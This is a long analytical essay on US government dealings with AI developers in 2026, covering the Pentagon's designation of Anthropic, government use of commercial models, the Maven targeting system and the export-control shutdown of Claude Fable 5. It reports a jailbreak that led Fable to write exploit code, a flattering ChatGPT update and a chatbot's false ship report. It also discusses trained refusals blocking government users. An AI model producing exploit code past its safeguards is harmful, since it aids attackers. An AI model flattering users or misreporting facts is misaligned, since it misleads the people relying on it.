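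The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Claude. The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo written the day before by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation before it, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The designation still kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence work, MeriTalk reported. Civilian agencies could use them. Press reports in April said that the National Security Agency,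 although part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon as "safety theater". The wording suggests that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards, while Anthropic also wanted prohibitions in the contract.

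In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions these agreements but does not name the companies or state the terms. Since Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, all eight very probably accepted "any lawful use".

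The fact sheet mainly describes a presidential memorandum that extends the same policy to the whole national security system. Agencies must quickly bring in models from several vendors and ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. Claude Gov already largely met the second requirement, because Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it.

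Having several suppliers reduces the harm any one of them can do by refusing. It also weakens the case for calling a refusal a threat to national security, at least once the alternatives are running. In February, not all of the alternatives were in place, and Anthropic has described Claude as the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model.

### One dispute under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Both let officials exclude risky suppliers of information technology, but they define the risk differently, and challenges under each go to a different court.

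| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
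| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The government acted on a contract refusal |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

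Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not be enough, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who held a different post.

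The wording of section 4713 is broader, and the result depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took it to mean skilful arrangement or control, with no bad motive needed. In its critical analysis *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

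Henderson's reading fits the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same sentence of the statute. Her warning is hard to answer because an ordinary software licence also lets a seller "deny" a use. The statute also requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but courts defer heavily to such findings when they concern national security.

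The judges also saw the technical risk differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

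By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and was arguing instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and had found nothing wrong. Testing cannot rule out an unexpected refusal from any supplier's model, since nobody can try every prompt in advance. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

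### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company refused the clause, so Katsas concluded that the refusal caused the designation.

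Lin made a similar argument for the opposite conclusion, noting that the two prohibitions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the press had reported the dispute. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Under the test Lin applied, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and she found that it had not proved this.

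Neither timeline shows whether the government was retaliating, because the refusal and the public criticism came to a head in the same week. The breadth of the measures is better evidence. Worry about Claude in military systems can explain why the Pentagon removed it from those systems, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why a defence contractor should end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed these wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. Retaliation is therefore a convincing explanation for the campaign as a whole, even if the Pentagon might have excluded Claude from its own systems anyway.

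### What the courts left open

Both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the government may not enforce the wider bans. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious contractors may therefore do roughly what Hegseth's unlawful order required.

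On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expected the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

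Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, or whether the uses they forbid would be legal. Neither had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply an unrestricted model, because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead. Henderson did not rule on the free speech claim, because she thought the statute settled the case. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough.

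### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its founders or trustees. If every supplier may add its own prohibitions, a military with eight suppliers may have to follow eight sets of rules. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and somebody has to interpret them, possibly in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

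Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability, on which a developer has expertise, just as an engine maker can state the conditions under which its engine is safe. That objection would weaken as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance was moral and political. Technical expertise gives a company no special authority on such questions, but a company does not need special authority to decline a sale. Anthropic had set out both limits from the beginning, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

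"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the June memorandum orders Hegseth to update it. Agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine that data into profiles of individuals. In June the White House promised that national security agencies would not conduct "unlawful surveillance", but Amodei's complaint is that the law itself is out of date.

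Both principles allow a simple outcome: the company refuses, the government buys elsewhere and neither punishes the other. Lin's order expressly leaves the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. The main difficulty is that contractors build Claude into their own products, so ending one contract does not remove it. The Pentagon told Lin that ordinary procurement rules would not solve this. She replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to cover it. Even if she was wrong about those rules, the problem would justify only a ban on Claude in defence work.

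Some members of Congress want to set rules for the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a law would apply to any model the Pentagon used, whereas a prohibition in one supplier's contract would no longer apply if the Pentagon switched to another supplier.

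## Governments that work with privately owned models

After a government signs a contract, its officials use the model in work that carries the state's authority. A benefits office drafts refusals with it, and a law clerk uses it to find precedents. An official still signs the result, but a private company trained the model and usually hosts it.

### Agencies, legislatures and courts

Governments mostly use privately owned models for office work, such as drafting, summarising and searching documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

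Britain has published more about results. In late 2024, its Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs largely on OpenAI's models, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly nine hours a month. Microsoft's list price was about $30 per user per month, so the time saved would be worth much more than the licence if those reports were right. But the Department for Business and Trade studied its own use of 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

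The US House of Representatives banned Copilot in March 2024 over data security, then began offering it to as many as 6,000 staff in late 2025. Legislative staff can use it to summarise bills and answer constituents' letters.

The best-documented uses of AI in courts are mistakes. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the rulings had been issued without the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases had been able to spot the errors because judges give written reasons. Judges in England and Wales have a version of Copilot on their work computers. Under their official guidance, they are personally responsible for whatever they issue, and using AI for legal research is not recommended.

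Officials may also need models to deal with the public's use of AI. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that one person can now send an agency large numbers of distinct, plausible comments or complaints, which the agency often has a legal duty to process. The agency can sort them with AI, but sorting errors then affect whose views officials read.

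### One decision, from training to signature

Suppose a woman claims disability benefit, and the agency's AI assistant summarises her file and drafts a refusal. The summary leaves out a doctor's note about her worst days. An official with forty files to clear reads the summary and signs the refusal.

| Step | Who can see the reasoning | Who can change it | Whom she can appeal to |
|---|---|---|---|
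| The developer trains the model, including how brief and how cautious it is | The developer's staff, in part | The developer | Nobody |
| Suppliers host the model and add filters and hidden instructions | The suppliers, and the agency if it asks | The suppliers | Nobody directly |
| The agency adds instructions, such as a 200-word limit on summaries | The agency, and auditors or courts that demand the text | The agency | The agency, a legislator or a court, if she learns of the instruction |
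| The model writes the summary and the draft | The official sees the text, but nobody can reliably verify how the model arrived at it | The official, by checking the file and editing | Nobody, until there is a decision |
| The official signs | The official, whom a tribunal can question | The official or a supervisor | A tribunal or court |

Her rights are strongest at the last step, where a tribunal can read the whole file, find the doctor's note and reverse the refusal without knowing why the summary omitted it. But the reversal doesn't fix the cause. If the word limit led to the omission, the same thing will happen to other claimants, and those who don't appeal may never find out.

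Finding the cause is difficult. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that courts have long experience of testing whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones. A model can also produce reasons, but they may not match the computation behind its answer. Trade secrecy may prevent investigators from examining the weights and training data, and a system that handles millions of cases makes too many decisions to review one by one. The paper recommends keeping decision records. In this example, the record would need at least the model version, the agency's instructions and the summary that the official read.

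European data protection law gives people rights against significant decisions made solely by automated means. An official's signature does not always take a decision outside this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An official who signs whatever an AI assistant drafts is in much the same position as that lender.

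American purchasing rules require suppliers to offer a feedback channel, but only for the officials who use the model. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked the government to open the channel proposed in a draft contract clause to affected communities and civil society groups. That would give a claimant somewhere to report a pattern of omissions, but no right to an answer.

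### Dependence on a supplier

An agency that switches to another company's model has to rewrite its instructions for the model, retest them on real cases, reconnect its databases, repeat security approvals and retrain staff. These costs grow as the agency uses the model more, while the first contract may cost almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access for $1, and Google then offered access for 47 cents per agency. These prices cannot cover the cost of serving a large agency.

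A cheap one-year trial is useful if the agency spends the year comparing products. But the agency may instead build its procedures around one product, which would leave it with little bargaining power when the price rises. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had won lasting federal business this way by offering security software for free. Agencies buying AI can protect themselves better than this example suggests, because several developers sell models of similar quality. To do so, they need to keep a second supplier's model tested and ready to use.

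A supplier that hosts a model can also change it while an agency is using it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. A similar change to a benefits office's assistant could alter how it treats claimants without anyone at the agency deciding that it should. The Pentagon avoids this problem with Claude Gov by testing each version before using it. Civilian agencies that rent a commercial service often have no such control.

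The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has tried to deal with this through its contracts. *AI for Government* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the GSA's March 2026 draft clause included duties on suppliers to manage changes. The clause would also have overridden the seller's own terms. A revised draft in June assigns separate duties to the companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it and deliver the finished product, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The GSA also asked whether the clause did enough about foreign-controlled suppliers, whose changes to a model could covertly affect government decisions.

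Agencies can lose a service overnight without the supplier causing it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which came about six months into the company's $1 offer. Civilian offices that had no complaint about the product had to find a replacement. A second supplier protects against this too, as does an open-weight model on the agency's own computers or a publicly built one, although a president could order agencies to stop using those as well.

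### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it when they buy language models. The order contains two principles:

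- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vought's memo mostly requires paperwork. Agencies must ask a supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for hidden instructions, content filters, results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages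 agencies to apply the principles there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) added it to its purchasing guidance in May.

The GSA's June draft goes further by requiring contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, which would bring the developer's training choices into the contract. A contractor that failed to fix a violation after written notice could also have to pay for removing the model, up to a cap. In other respects the June draft was milder than the March one. It dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a phrase that gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma.

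Critics object that such rules can affect many people outside government. Developers usually train one general model and sell it to everyone, so a company that retrains its model to satisfy federal buyers also changes the answers that students, journalists and voters get. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell mentions the order as an example of efforts to turn language models into "political-cultural chokepoints".

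The government can reply that any customer may specify what it buys, and that nobody has to sell to it. Suppliers could also meet many of the requirements with a separate federal version or extra instructions, leaving the public model unchanged. Models would not be neutral without the rules either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a developer's own values enter government along with the model, and that these values matter most in agencies without the skill or authority to change the defaults.

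These replies answer the objection to neutrality as a goal better than they answer the objection to who enforces it. The term "ideological dogmas" has no precise definition, and officials who work for the president decide whether a model promotes them. A later president could use the same term against quite different answers. Since developers can't predict these judgments, the safest commercial choice is to train the general model to avoid annoying whoever is in office. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has done this, because companies rarely explain individual training choices.

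### Maven in the Iran war

Military targeting is one of the most dangerous government uses of AI. The data company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or field. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

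The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Planners had chosen many of the targets beforehand, and teams worked in parallel. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control harder.

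Maven is a specialised platform, but general-purpose models were also used in the war. Press reports say that Claude is part of Maven, and International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) covers Iran's allegation that American forces used both. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in court, acknowledged using his company's AI to enable strikes. These reports do not show that either model helped to select a particular target. Anthropic could not determine this from its own records, because it cannot see prompts on military networks.

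*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a clearer case of a general-purpose model misleading the military. An analyst's chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship.

### Responsibility for the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated the school from a neighbouring military base. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

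The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The UN mission, an Associated Press investigation and unnamed US officials all agree that they were. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran.

How the school became a target is less certain. The explanation comes mainly from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg, whose reporting Torpey summarises. They said a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated records. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one,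 and no specialist in this work reviewed the site before the launch.

Nobody has shown that software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The check was therefore technically possible, but this does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features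 and so don't get them.

If the officials' account is right, most of the responsibility lies with the government. It kept the outdated record, cut the staff who might have caught it and set the pace of the attack. Palantir may share some of the blame if it knew users expected Maven to detect bad data and did not tell them otherwise, but no published evidence shows whether it did. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

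The UN mission assigned responsibility to the United States as a state. According to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the country had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

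Congress has had little success getting an explanation. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in the school strike in Iran. Lawmakers made another request in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and in October Representative Jason Crow asked when the findings would be published. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

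## Government orders to withdraw, supply or hand over a model

As a customer, the US government has to accept a developer's terms or buy elsewhere. But if a law allows it, the government can also order a developer to supply a model, hand over its weights or withdraw it from users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide within five hours. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model.

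### Orders to supply a model

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept a contract that promotes national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. The government pays for what it receives, and customers cannot claim damages for delays the order causes. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

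Under this power the Pentagon could probably make Anthropic reserve server capacity for military work. Hegseth's threat in February went further, because he wanted Claude without its restrictions. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two prohibitions were regular terms, and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment, and that it was ordering the same software. That reply is reasonable for limits written into a contract but weak for trained refusals, because removing those means training a new model. No court has ruled on the question.

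The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, their protections for the weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn from such reports that a dangerous model exists, but this part of the Act gives them no power to stop its release.

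### Orders to hand over the weights

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually set at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Officials also need a law that authorises the taking, because the amendment does not. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but that law covers "articles or materials", which may not include a file of model weights.

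Weights are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Compensation for taking them would be hard to set. The owner of a seized steel mill no longer has the mill, but a developer can go on selling access to a model after the government copies its weights. The developer might lose one customer if the government used the copy only for its own work, but it could lose much of its business if the copy leaked. Compensation could therefore range from a licence fee to a large part of the company's value, which for Anthropic was $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

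An order to withdraw a model gives the developer a much weaker claim to compensation, because the government acquires nothing. Courts weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. Customers have even less chance of compensation. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a company with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel got nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the contract.

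### The steel seizure case

In April 1952 President Truman expected a steel strike and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving the president a similar power in 1947. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government 6 to 3. It held that a president's order needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private companies to keep production going.

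Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the main one. In Jackson's view, a president has most power when Congress has authorised the action, least when Congress has opposed it, and an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent. A president who seized a developer's weights citing only an emergency would be in much the same position as Truman. Relying on an existing statute that seems to cover the action is safer, though the courts then have to decide whether it does.

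### Export controls by private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. Normally the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes rules that apply to everyone. But BIS can send one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

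If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not a permanent resident.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

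- Section 4817 of U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security". Several agencies have to identify these together, in a process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce can then control them, including by informing a single company.
- A regulation of BIS applies where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

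### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

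Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved the list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The flaw was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, had found it and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

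Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Amodei had refused to act and officials then imposed the controls reluctantly. By both the official's and the source's accounts, Anthropic received the order less than a day after hearing the government's objection.

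The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### The evidence against Fable

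In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had to work from a report it believed was the basis of the order.

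In Amazon's tests, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that other models could do the same, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts its result. Amazon's report alone is therefore poor evidence that Fable gave attackers something new.

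Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The government also has a stronger argument that does not depend on how serious this jailbreak was. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Outsiders found a gap in those safeguards within two days, and Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If officials wait for proof of a serious jailbreak, that proof may come from an attack. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, had little sympathy for a company that advertises its product as a munition, saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

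This argument would support a short pause for Fable while experts checked the safeguards, but it supports the actual order less well. American criminals can misuse Fable as easily as foreign ones, and the order singled out foreigners because export law does. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which many of them needed for defence.

### How the models came back

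Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

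On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5, so the government kept some control over access after the order ended.

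Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also agreed to:

- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- report significant jailbreaks quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
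- work with other companies on a voluntary security standard

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion.

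The government did not release Lutnick's first letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. In late July, Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the order had involved no independent validation and no public written record. Lutnick's second letter mentions "significant progress" and a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases", without details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or pressure from customers and allies ended the ban.

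### Whether using a model counts as an export

Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never receive the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

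Commerce could argue that access to a model counts as a release of technology because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

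A better argument is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled "technology". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the term includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An answer containing working attack code might qualify, and the user does receive it. But most answers contain no such information. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards let too many dangerous answers through, which Anthropic disputes.

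The order has its strongest legal basis where it covers model weights, which are clearly technology. Applied to weights, it would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company needed to fix the safeguards. The legal basis for banning ordinary users looks weak. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. It is also unclear whether the agencies ever held the public consultation that section 4817 requires. If the statutes do not cover access, the government can rely only on the president's own powers, and *Youngstown* makes those a poor basis for controlling a private company's product.

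### Speed without a settled appeal

The order took one evening to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, which could be far too slow in a real emergency. But the order also cut off vetted cyber defenders in allied countries, and it could not restrict Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that Anthropic found could produce the same exploit demonstration.

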